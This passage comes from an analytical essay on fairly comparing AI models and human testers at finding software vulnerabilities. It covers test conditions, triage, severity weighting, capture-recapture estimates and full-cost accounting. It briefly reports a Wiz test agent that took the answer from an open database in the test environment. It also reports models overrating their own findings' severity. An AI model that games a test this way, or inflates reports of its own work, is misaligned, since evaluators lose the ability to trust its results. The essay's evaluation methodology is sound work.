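Fort copied out the faulty function, a short block of code, and sent it to each model in a single request. For a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, Fort also explained which value an attacker could control. All eight models recognised the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). For the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, the request hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved, but only one of eight models worked out the full explanation.

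Fort argues that a good harness would narrow the search in much the same way, so the system around a model matters more than the model. But Fort acknowledges that these scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan.

A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each three times on both versions. They flagged the faulty version every time, as would a program that called everything vulnerable, but they called the repaired one safe in only 6 of 18 runs. Fort also ran a seventh model once on the repaired version, and it too was wrong.

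A test that gives the model only a vulnerable function can't show how often it raises false alarms, which matter much more when it has to search a whole project. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and ten are vulnerable. A model that recognises all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false alarms, and only about 2% of its reports will be right.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing helps by giving five models eight attempts at each of the two bugs with the whole file, and eight more with only the relevant function. With the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs and as a secondary finding in another 18. With only the function, four of the five models found the FreeBSD flaw in 31 of their 32 combined runs. On the OpenBSD bug, the models spotted at least part of the problem in 32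 of 40 runs, but they identified all three of its components in only four, and in one of those four the model concluded that the code was safe.

These results strongly support the critics' claim that locating the function is most of the work. They don't show that the older models can't find the bugs, because a model that rarely succeeds can easily fail in all eight runs. The setup may also matter. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but reproduced it in Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models*, where scanning a file cost less than $30.

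AISLE responded by scanning whole codebases. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple harness with cheap models found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same harness with two other small models on about 50 FreeBSD files. It found the known flaw on a second run, but among many false positives. Cheap models can contribute to a real search, but sorting their reports adds to the cost.

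Another weakness of all the tests on Anthropic's publicised bugs is that Mythos Preview automatically scores 100%, because Anthropic chose bugs that the model had found. A fair test must not draw its bugs only from one competitor's successes.

### Ten websites and a professional tester

Narrowing the search made a measurable difference in a study by Wiz, a cloud-security company, and Irregular, a lab that tests AI models' security skills. *AI Agents vs Humans*, published in January 2026, describes ten websites, each with a planted vulnerability based on a real incident. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had to exploit each flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. All three models solved the same nine of the ten challenges. Counting failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

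The researchers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved from site to site and often failed to follow up promising leads, whereas the human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting. These were 2025 models, and Wiz notes that later ones are more capable.

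Despite its title, the article does not measure agents against people on the ten sites. An experienced penetration tester solved all ten challenges beforehand to make sure they were fair, so the human score was perfect by design. Wiz does not report how long this took or what it cost. The article lists bounties for eight of the kinds of flaw, from $2,000 to $27,500, next to the agents' costs. But a bounty pays for a new discovery on a real site, while the agents started with the information that a flaw was there.

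The one timed comparison comes from a real security incident, where investigators were trying to find out how an attacker had got in. An agent worked for an hour, made about 500 tool calls and failed. A person then found an exposed management page with a default password in about five minutes. But the agent started with a few web directories from an earlier scan (about five according to Wiz, three according to Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*) and never looked beyond them. The person had watched the agent fail, and then scanned with a list of 350,000 possible paths, compared with about 60,000 in the earlier scan. The person still deserves credit for realising that the search was too narrow. A fair comparison would start both from the same alert, with the same lists and no knowledge of each other's attempts.

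### The remaining conditions

Access to source code can change which competitor comes out ahead, or by how much. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* cites tests by XBOW, a company that builds hacking agents, in which Mythos Preview substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 when both had to work from a website's code alone. Access to documentation also matters. Three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl were false reports because the documentation already covered the behaviour. If only the human side knows what the documentation says, the agent will produce more false reports for a reason largely unrelated to its ability to read code.

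Network access is harder to settle. If the test uses past bugs, an agent or a person with web access may look up the answer, so the organisers should block access for both. But in a penetration test, searching public information is part of the job. Wiz's agents left one challenge unsolved because they never searched public code repositories for leaked passwords. Blocking the web would have made that challenge impossible for everyone. The organisers could instead give both sides the same saved copies of the permitted pages.

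The rules also have to specify which actions are allowed. In one of Wiz's runs, an agent that had run out of ways to attack the website took the answer from an open database it found in the test environment. Wiz then fixed the environment. Other organisers should expect the same behaviour, decide in advance to void such runs, and check the logs of both people and agents.

The agents and the people should follow the same rule about when to stop, whether that means using all the allotted time or stopping when they choose. If the agents may stop whenever they think they have finished but the people have to search for a full week, a lower total for the agents may only mean that they stopped early.

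### What cannot be made identical

A fair comparison should give both sides the same task, information and rules, but let each work in its normal way, because some differences in how they work are part of what it is meant to measure. For example, agents can run in parallel and through the night. Limiting them to one at a time for eight hours a day would make the conditions look equal, but it would remove an advantage that a real buyer would get.

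Twenty agents running for 12 hours do 240 agent-hours of work overnight, while five people working eight hours a day need six working days for the same number of hours. A comparison at equal elapsed time would favour the agents, and one at equal working hours would hide how much sooner they finish. The organisers should report both, as well as the comparison at equal cost, and include the validated findings after a day, a week and the full period.

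Graphical interfaces cause the opposite problem. People can click through almost any program, but some agents work mainly through text commands. Leaving out tasks that need a mouse would favour the agents, but if those tasks are included, an agent may fail because it lacks a tool rather than because it can't recognise vulnerabilities. It is best to keep these tasks if they are part of the job and to report their results separately. Building a connection that lets the agent use the interface counts as setup.

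People also learn during a study. Someone who has spent three days on one program may search a similar one faster, whereas a new agent run usually starts without any memory of the last. Organisers can give people the programs in different orders, so that practice doesn't always improve results on the same program. If the agents keep notes between runs, the order needs to vary for them too.

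## Deciding what counts as a finding

After both sides have searched the same code under the same rules, the organisers have to score their reports. A vulnerability report goes through several stages before the program is repaired, and some reports drop out at nearly every stage. The stage at which the organisers count reports can decide which side wins, so they should choose it before the search begins.

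### From report to patch

A searcher first submits a report that describes the flaw and what an attacker could do with it. An assessor tries to reproduce the flaw, merges reports of the same bug, and rates the severity of whatever remains. The software's maintainers then decide whether to accept each flaw as a vulnerability and, if they do, eventually release a patch. The lead can change between these stages, as an invented example with two searchers shows.

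| Stage | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Submitted | 100 | 40 |
| Reproduced | 60 | 36 |
| Distinct | 35 | 32 |
| Distinct and rated high or critical | 8 | 14 |
| Accepted by the maintainers, any severity | 24 | 28 |
| Patched within 90 days, any severity | 20 | 15 |

A reports anything suspicious and leads for the first three stages. B then leads on serious bugs and acceptances, but the bugs A finds are easier to fix, so A has more patches after 90 days. The ranking of real tools also depends on the measure. When Semgrep tested 17 setups on access-control flaws, Mythos came fifth on precision and fifteenth on recall.

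For a productivity claim, the best main measure is the number of validated findings. A rejected report gives the defender nothing, and the number of patches depends heavily on how busy the maintainers are. The organisers still need to count all submitted reports, because somebody has to read each one.

Removing duplicates requires a written rule. If one missing length check causes crashes in six places, a searcher could claim one bug or six. A workable rule is to count one finding per mistake in the code, however many symptoms it has. Public identifiers can't replace this rule because one finding can have more than one identifier. At least four findings on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard have two CVE records each (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). When both sides independently find the same bug, both should get credit.

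### Anthropic's open-source figures

The largest public set of stage-by-stage counts comes from Anthropic's scan of open-source software. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Assessors, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be valid (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

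Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the 1,752 reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. The firms may have received the most convincing ones first. With a random sample, this estimate would have a sampling error of only about 120 either way. If the remaining 4,450 were instead confirmed at half the rate of the reviewed ones, the total would be about 2,480. The 1,094 confirmed cases are the only part of the estimate that does not depend on how Anthropic chose what to check.

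The 62.4% also does not cover the other 16,817 candidates, which the model rated medium or low. Assessors had reviewed only about 150 of them, less than 1%, and some may be more serious than their ratings. A random sample would resolve much of this uncertainty with little work. Checking 200 candidates from either group would be enough to estimate its validity rate to within about seven percentage points.

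The totals for all severities have since grown considerably. The November column also includes candidates from other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
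| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The rows are not successive subsets, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings reported by November straight to maintainers without outside review. "Valid" includes bugs that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied, so the dashboard doesn't count acceptances. Maintainers can accept far fewer findings than were labeled "confirmed". For example, curl's security team accepted one of five.

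Duplicates can also go unnoticed until after they are reported. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals fell between October and November, partly because many of the findings already reported turned out to duplicate Anthropic's other findings.

Anthropic considers patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact than its count of valid findings. But patches are a poor way to compare two searchers, because a searcher who overwhelms the maintainers will have a low patch rate even if every report is correct. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

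### What a machine can check

The reliability of a validity rate depends on the kind of bug. Memory-safety bugs have a near-perfect automatic check. In languages such as C, a faulty program can write past the end of a block of memory or keep using a block after releasing it. AddressSanitizer, a widely used testing tool, builds a copy of the program that checks for such accesses, stops when one happens and reports the line responsible. If a searcher supplies an input that triggers an error, anyone can rerun it and see the same error.

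The check is near-perfect rather than perfect because it proves that a memory error occurred, but not that the error is dangerous. A searcher may have triggered the error by calling an internal function with values that the full program would never pass to it. Even an error that can occur in the full program may only cause a crash, after which the user can restart the program.

In a logic flaw, the program does what its code specifies but allows something it should not. Suppose a customer changes the number in a web address from 124 to 125 and sees a different invoice. This is a serious vulnerability if the invoice belongs to a stranger, but it may be a feature if it belongs to a colleague with a shared account. No general tool can distinguish the two cases, because the answer depends on what the owners intended. Organisers can automate part of the check, but only for rules they have thought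 of and written down. For instance, they can hide a secret string in one user's records and test whether another user can retrieve it.

Roughly two-thirds of the public CVE records on Anthropic's November dashboard describe out-of-bounds memory access or the use of freed memory. This may help explain the dashboard's high validity rate of 94.2%, which would be a poor predictor of the rate in a search for logic flaws. Rates also vary between organisations. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives from three models, and that the rate fell as the company taught them about the environment they were searching. According to Anthropic, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare considered Mythos Preview's false positive rate better than that of human testers.

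Asking several AI models to vote does not replace the missing check. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, had three models judge whether vulnerabilities were exploitable and took the majority verdict. Voting barely helped, because the models tended to be wrong about the same cases. Evaluators should therefore have people assess logic flaws, and should report them separately from memory-safety bugs. Otherwise, a side that concentrates on memory-safety bugs will look more accurate than one that attempts the harder work of finding logic flaws.

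### Blind triage

In blind triage, assessors do not know whether a person or an AI wrote the report. Maintainers have received large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, so an assessor who knows that a model wrote a report may give up on it sooner. But a tired assessor may also accept a well-written report too easily. Cisco's blueprint for an AI security system, quoted by Axios, warns that models make fluent, confident and plausible claims.

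Even a modest bias among assessors can affect the result. If each side submits 50 genuine vulnerabilities, and assessors wrongly reject 20% of the AI's but only 4% of the people's, the AI will be credited with 40 and the people with 48.

A report's style often reveals its author even after names are removed. An editor who takes no part in the assessment should therefore put every report into the same template, with fields for the affected code, the conditions needed, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the evidence and the likely consequence. The editor must not repair weak arguments or add missing steps. Two assessors then judge each report separately, in random order, and a third settles disagreements. Mixing in some known vulnerabilities and some known false reports shows how often the assessors are wrong.

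At the end, the assessors should guess who wrote each report. If half the reports came from AI and the assessors guess correctly about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are right 80% of the time, the blinding failed, and the organisers should report that.

The comparison must also prevent either side from changing its reports after seeing the verdicts. On its dashboard, Anthropic posts a hash of a finding before publishing it. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Each side in a comparison could likewise submit hashes of its reports at the end of the search and reveal the reports later.

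Maintainers are harder to blind than a panel, since they may ask reporters questions or require them to disclose AI use. The panel can judge every report first, before the organisers send the confirmed ones to the maintainers under the real authors' names. If the maintainers reject many more of one side's confirmed findings, somebody should look into why.

### Severity and how to weight it

Counting all findings equally rewards a side for reporting trivial ones. Weighting them by severity avoids this but makes the score depend on who rates them. AI models have tended to overrate their own findings. Help Net Security describes 27 Mythos Preview findings with CVE records. The model and outside assessors rated these findings as follows.

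| Severity | Model's rating | Outside rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model's severity ratings differed from the outside ratings for 14 of the 27 bugs, and were too high for 13 of them. With weights of 10 for a critical bug, 5 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low, the model's ratings total 163 and the outside ratings total 108. A side that graded its own work this way would score about 50% above its true score.

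Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running jobs, as critical, but the program's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. An attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, and could affect only jobs they knew about. Such errors are understandable, because someone reading only the source code can easily miss these conditions.

An earlier figure looked much better, with Anthropic saying in April that contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The essay on Schneier on Security called this incomplete because Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate. A high agreement rate can also be partly due to chance. If two assessors each independently rate 90% of reports as high and the rest as medium, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A study should report how far the agreement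 exceeds chance.

Echo ran a more direct test in November 2026, using Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to scan three widely used open-source projects. According to *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), the models rated 55 of their distinct findings high or critical. Echo tried to exploit all 55. It confirmed the rating for 31 (56%), another 11 worked but did much less damage than reported, and 13 did not work at all. GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings, so some of those 13 may have failed because the exploit was bad.

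No set of severity weights is right for everyone. Ten medium bugs may matter more than one critical bug to a company that rarely uses the feature containing the critical one. Organisers should fix their weights in advance, publish the number of findings at each severity level, and check whether another reasonable set of weights would change the winner. A scoring rule can also give points for technical difficulty, as in the 2025 contest between agents and professional penetration testers, but those points measure skill more than value to the defender.

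### Whether AI finds more valuable bugs

Two analyses of public records give some evidence of how much AI-found vulnerabilities matter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined records from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the main figures. Half of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably found could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found vulnerabilities low risk and 58% medium risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others.

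AI therefore appears to find fewer trivial bugs, but in the same figures only about 3% of each group is above medium risk. Google's researchers think the difference between the groups largely reflects how people use the systems, since research programmes point AI agents at infrastructure and sensitive security boundaries. Human experts assigned to the same code might find equally serious bugs. The records are also incomplete, because they have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE record.

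VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited vulnerabilities, considers this close to the overall rate and sees no sign that AI-found bugs are inherently more likely to be exploited.

With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The comparison with VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4% is also uneven. That rate is the number of vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in the half-year divided by the number published in it, and about 30% of the exploited ones had been public for more than a year. Most AI-found vulnerabilities are presumably much newer, so attackers have had less time to use them. Their eventual exploitation rate could be higher than average.

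Finding a bug can be valuable even if it is never exploited, since the point of finding it first is to fix it before attackers use it. Exploitation is also too rare and too slow to be a useful score for a study with a few hundred findings. At a rate of 1.3%, a side with 100 findings would expect about one exploited bug, so one more exploit reported a month later could reverse the ranking.

### Estimating the bugs that everyone missed

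Validation removes false findings but does not show how many real ones both sides missed. When there are three or more searches, organisers can extend the two-search overlap estimate with the Chao2 estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from repeated, incomplete surveys.

In Echo's test, the three models initially raised 446 potential findings. Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable problems, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct potential issues (Mitchell, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, 2026). Of these, 100 were each raised by only one model, 20 by two, and 1 by all three (IT Business Net, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

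Let m be the number of searches, S the number of distinct issues found, Q₁ the number that exactly one search found, and Q₂ the number that exactly two found. Then

estimated total = S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

For Echo's test, this is

121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288.

Together, the three models would then have missed at least 167 issues. On average, each found about 48, which is 39% of the combined list but only 17% of the estimated total. A side's share of the combined list is therefore likely to overstate the share of all issues it found.

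The formula follows from assuming that there are N issues and that each search has the same chance p of finding any one of them. On average, three searches will miss N(1 − p)³ issues, find 3Np(1 − p)² exactly once, and find 3Np²(1 − p) exactly twice. Squaring the number found once and dividing by three times the number found twice gives N(1 − p)³, the number missed. With Echo's counts, that is 100²/(3 × 20), or about 167, and p is one in six. Statisticians call the result a lower bound because, if some issues are harder to find than others, the hardest ones hardly ever appear in the counts and the true number missed will be higher.

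The bound is valid only if the searches are independent, the code stays the same, each search is about equally likely to find a given issue, and the assessors match duplicates correctly. When models tend to miss the same issues, as HackerOne's did, the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if the searchers cover different parts of the program. For example, if three people each search a different third and find every bug in their part, they will have missed nothing, but because their findings don't overlap, the formula will imply an enormous number of missed bugs.

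Something like this may have happened in Echo's test. Smith describes a flaw that only Mythos reported. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol examined it for a different kind of attack.

Echo had also not confirmed all 121 candidate issues. A false finding is likely to come from only one model, and the formula squares the number of single-model issues. If 24 of the 100 single-model issues were false and everything else was real, the estimate would fall from 288 to about 193. Even if all 121 are real, the 95% interval from chance alone is very roughly 210 to 420. Echo also sells a service that runs several models together, so it has a commercial interest in finding that their results differ.

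Echo ran each model only once per project, so the low overlap does not prove that the models have different abilities. Three runs of Mythos might have overlapped almost as little as one run of each model did. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and considers the variation between runs more useful than the ranking. Cloudflare also found that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target, but an organisation deciding whether to pay for a second model needs to know whether it would add more than a second run of the first.

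A study with people and agents can separate these effects by having several people search independently and running each agent several times. The organisers can then compare the overlap in findings within each side with the overlap between the two sides. If two experts share 40% of their findings, two agent runs share 50%, and an expert and an agent share only 10%, the two sides are probably finding different kinds of bugs. Planting a few dozen bugs in the same code would help check the estimate.

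## Adding up the full cost of each side

To measure productivity, the organisers have to divide the number of validated findings by the cost of the search. AI companies tend to publish the price of computing and employers tend to think of wages, but each is only part of the total cost.

### What belongs on the bill

| Cost | AI side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Every model run, including failures, and the machines that run the target | Pay or fees for every hour, including hours that find nothing |
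| Setup | Building and testing the harness, compiling the target | Recruitment, compiling the target, learning the code |
| Ordinary tools | Fuzzers, analysers, debuggers | The same |
| Management | Experts who choose targets, write instructions and restart runs | Meetings, dividing the work, comparing notes |
| Unused capacity | Reserved machines standing idle | Holidays, training, gaps between projects |
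| Triage | Checking every candidate | Checking every report |

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* models the cost of fuzzing as a one-time setup cost, a cost for each iteration and a cost for handling each bug. With small changes the same model fits people and agents:

full cost = S/k + nR + mT.

S is the setup cost, and k is the number of searches that share it. R is the price of one run or working day, including supervision, and n is the number of runs or days the search uses. T is the cost of checking one report, and m is the number of reports.

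The choice of k can matter a lot. A harness that takes a $150,000-a-year engineer three months to build adds $37,500 to the cost of a search if it is used once, but only $375 per search if it is used a hundred times. People have setup costs too, since an expert who has learned a program can search the next version sooner. The organisers should therefore report the costs of a first search and a repeat search separately. Coordination is easier to overlook than setup costs. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of how to organise bug-hunting teams, offers evidence that a breadth-first approach makes them more effective, so a comparison is as unfair when the human team is badly organised as when the harness is badly built.

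The price of computing also depends on who is paying and when. According to R&D World, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A team using free credits pays nothing for the model, but an organisation that repeats the search without them would pay the list price. List prices also change quickly. By the summer of 2026, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If organisers publish token counts as well as dollar costs, readers can recalculate the total at current prices.

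### Four prices for the same expert

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* estimates that a security engineer costs about $150,000 a year, including salary and overheads, or $72 an hour. The hourly rate assumes 2,080 hours of work a year, which is 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, with no holidays or meetings. If the engineer spends only 1,200 of those hours searching, each hour of searching costs $125. Hiring from outside costs more. Professional penetration testers typically charge $2,000 to $2,500 a day, or roughly $250 to $310 an hour, according to Slashdot's *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans* (2025), a summary of a press report.

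The right price to use for human work depends on the decision. The bare wage suits paid overtime, because the employer already covers the desk, the equipment and the benefits. For a new post, the better figure is the loaded cost plus recruitment. For a firm that needs one test next month, it is a consultancy's day rate, which also has to cover the consultancy's idle weeks. For a firm that wants to pay only for results, it is the bounty plus the cost of reading rejected reports.

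A week of searching costs about $2,900 at Contrast's hourly figure and $10,000 to $12,500 at a consultant's day rate. If an AI search finds the same bugs for $5,000, it costs more than using employees' spare time but half the price of a consultant or less.

### The OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches

Carlini and colleagues report that their thousand OpenBSD runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old TCP flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight." Their harness points each agent at a different file, so to spend only $50, somebody would have had to know which file to choose and that this run would succeed.

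At $2,000 to $2,500 a day, $20,000 buys 8 to 10 days of a professional tester's time. If "several dozen" means 40, the tester would have to produce four or five findings a day to match that number.

But the $20,000 covers only the searching. Anthropic also hired professionals to check reports before disclosure, and its researchers reused a harness from earlier exercises. It has not published what either cost for OpenBSD, so the table below uses assumptions. In every case, labour costs $2,250 a day and the search produces 40 candidates. In the cheapest case, 90% of the candidates are valid, roughly the rate among those reviewed in Anthropic's open-source scan. In the most expensive case, 20% are valid, the share that curl's security team accepted.

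| | Cheap case | Middle case | Dear case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model usage | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Setup and supervision | $4,500 (2 days) | $11,250 (5 days) | $45,000 (20 days) |
| Triage of 40 candidates | $22,500 (¼ day each) | $45,000 (½ day each) | $90,000 (1 day each) |
| Full cost | $47,000 | $76,250 | $155,000 |
| Validated findings | 36 | 28 | 8 |
| Cost per validated finding | $1,300 | $2,700 | $19,400 |
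| Rate at which people break even | 3.3 a day | 1.5 a day | 1 every 7.5 days |

In the last row, people have a budget equal to the full cost and pay the same price for triage, assuming 90% of their reports are valid. In the middle case, $76,250 pays for 34 days. The team must submit 31 reports to reach 28 validated findings, and checking those reports takes about 16 days. That leaves 18 days to learn the code and search it, so the team must find about one and a half vulnerabilities a day.

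Nobody ran such a team. In code that experts have audited this heavily, 3.3 findings a day seems far beyond what people could do, but one every seven or eight days may be achievable. The testers in Yu and colleagues' trial averaged 5.6 valid findings in eight hours without AI, but penetration testing is too different from auditing an operating system's source code for that rate to be much help.

Raising the model's price by 50% adds 13% to the full cost in the middle case, whereas halving the share of valid candidates doubles the cost of each validated finding.

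The FFmpeg search was smaller. Its several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000, about the price of four to five tester-days. By April 2026, FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the vulnerabilities in version 8.1, and many more were still in private disclosure. Dividing the full cost by three gives about $3,300 per vulnerability, which is too high because it leaves out those still in disclosure. If the search produced 12 valid findings in total, the cost would be about $830 each.

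Triage was probably cheaper here, because AddressSanitizer confirmed the memory errors and the researchers had not seen a false positive. Somebody still had to remove duplicates and judge severity. If that took a quarter of a day for each of the 12 vulnerabilities, it would add $6,750, for a total of $16,750. The same money would pay a human team for about seven days. Three of those would go on the same checks, and nobody tested whether a team could find 12 vulnerabilities in the remaining four days or so, in a program that fuzzers have tested for years, either.

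Both prices also come from successful searches. An organisation that scans hundreds of projects pays for the searches that find little too, so its average cost per finding may be higher than either example suggests.

### The labour inside an AI campaign

Contrast Security reports an extreme case in which checking an AI's findings would cost far more than the scan that produced them. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast estimates that triage, at half an hour per finding, would cost about $128,000, or 400 times as much as the scan.

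Contrast sells a rival kind of security product, and a sensible team wouldn't spend the full $128,000. It would start with the 1,000 findings that the model rated as high severity, for $36,000, or check a random hundred for $3,600 and stop if nearly all were false. Still, the triage cost per valid finding depends heavily on the share of reports that are valid. At $36 a report, it is $40 if 90% are valid and $3,600 if 1% are.

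Spending more on the search can reduce the work of checking its findings. Contrast tried using specialised agents to trace how data moved through the program, and their findings were much better. It estimated from a partial scan that covering the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model usage and $65,000 to $150,000 in total. By these estimates, the better scan would cost about as much as the cheap one once triage is included.

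Contrast also tried having a panel of three models do the triage. The panel confirmed 14.9% of 523 findings, and engineers who reviewed the results judged half of those false. On those figures, people would have to check only about 78 reports to find 39 real bugs, at $72 per real bug. But the panel left another 57% of the findings undecided. Ignoring them would save a team a lot of money, but it would miss an unknown number of real bugs.

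The security consultancy SRLabs uses AI late in its code audits, after people understand the system. Its *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* says that checking the findings and putting them in context are still the largest cost.

Someone other than the searcher often bears that cost. If each of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November 2026 took a maintainer one hour at $72, the work was worth about $366,000. Anthropic has promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. A company might reasonably leave maintainers' time off its own budget, but a study of what AI does for security as a whole has to include it.

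The fullest public account of a campaign's costs comes from Tenable, a security company that tested Mythos Preview on its own products. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that 11 experts spent more than 500 hours and 40 billion tokens on the work. *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives one engineer's costs. In June, the engineer used 10.1 billion tokens in 71 runs on 37 code repositories, which comes to $41,718 at the list price of Claude Mythos 5.

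If the whole campaign used tokens in the same proportions, 40 billion tokens would cost about $165,000. The 500 hours of labour would cost $36,000 at Contrast's rate for an employee, or $125,000 to $156,000 at consultants' day rates. On these estimates, labour made up roughly a fifth to a half of the total, even though the work was largely a test of an AI model.

The engineer's bill also shows that budgeting from a typical run can greatly underestimate the total. The median run cost $47, but the mean was $588 and the most expensive run cost over $9,000. Seventy-one runs at the median price would have cost about $3,300, or 8% of the actual bill.

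Tenable writes that the model makes one senior researcher as productive as five, but gives no count of validated findings to support this. Even if the claim is true, the gain per dollar could be small or negative. A year of usage at the June rate would cost about $500,000. If an expert's loaded cost is w, one expert with the model costs w + $500,000 and five experts cost 5w, so the costs are equal when w is $125,000. At $150,000, the expert with the model costs $650,000 and the five cost $750,000, an equal-output ratio of only 1.15. At Mythos Preview's original list price, which was two and a half times as high, the expert with the model would cost almost twice as much as the five for the same usage.

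### The $152 task

One of the most quoted prices for AI security work comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for planted vulnerabilities and tried to repair them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and noted that bug bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* then reported $152 as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability.

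The slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney) define a task success as any one of four things: an input that triggers a vulnerability, a patch, a correct verdict on a static analyser's warning, or a "bundle" that links several of these. A single vulnerability could therefore produce several successes for each team, so the cost per success is neither the cost of finding a vulnerability nor the cost of finding and patching one.

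Carney's slides also give the total spending, $359,000. The teams found 54 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones, so each distinct vulnerability cost about $5,000, or 33 times the famous figure. Only $82,000 went on AI models. Most of the rest paid for cloud computing, which an estimate based on tokens alone would miss.

It is not clear how DARPA arrived at $152. Dividing the total by that figure implies about 2,360 successes. But the figures in *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), add up to only 590 submissions without duplicates, of which roughly 430 were correct. That would be about $835 per correct submission. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same bug.

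The $5,000 figure is also flawed, because it spreads the cost of seven separate searches over one combined list. Individually, the teams spent between about $900 and $7,800 per correct proof of a vulnerability, and that money also paid for their patches. None of these figures includes the two years of work that went into the systems. The $8.5 million in prizes won by the top three teams is a very rough stand-in for the cost of that work. Spread over the 72 vulnerabilities from the final, it would add $118,000 to the cost of each. But the teams have released their systems as open source, and if people eventually use them to find 72,000 vulnerabilities, the added cost would fall to $118 each.

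Zhang and colleagues also ran a baseline of ordinary tools, which most published AI searches lack. Fuzzers without any AI found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities in 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $450 at an assumed five cents an hour. The researchers ran them only on the parts of each program known to lead to a planted bug, so a real search would cost several times as much, but it would still be cheap.

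The competing systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities that these fuzzers missed. For a defender who would have run fuzzers anyway, AI added those 22. Dividing the whole $359,000 among them gives about $16,000 each. That overstates their cost, because the money also paid for patches and for finding real vulnerabilities, but it shows how much the cost per finding can rise when the comparison leaves out bugs that ordinary tools would have caught.

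### Why later findings cost more

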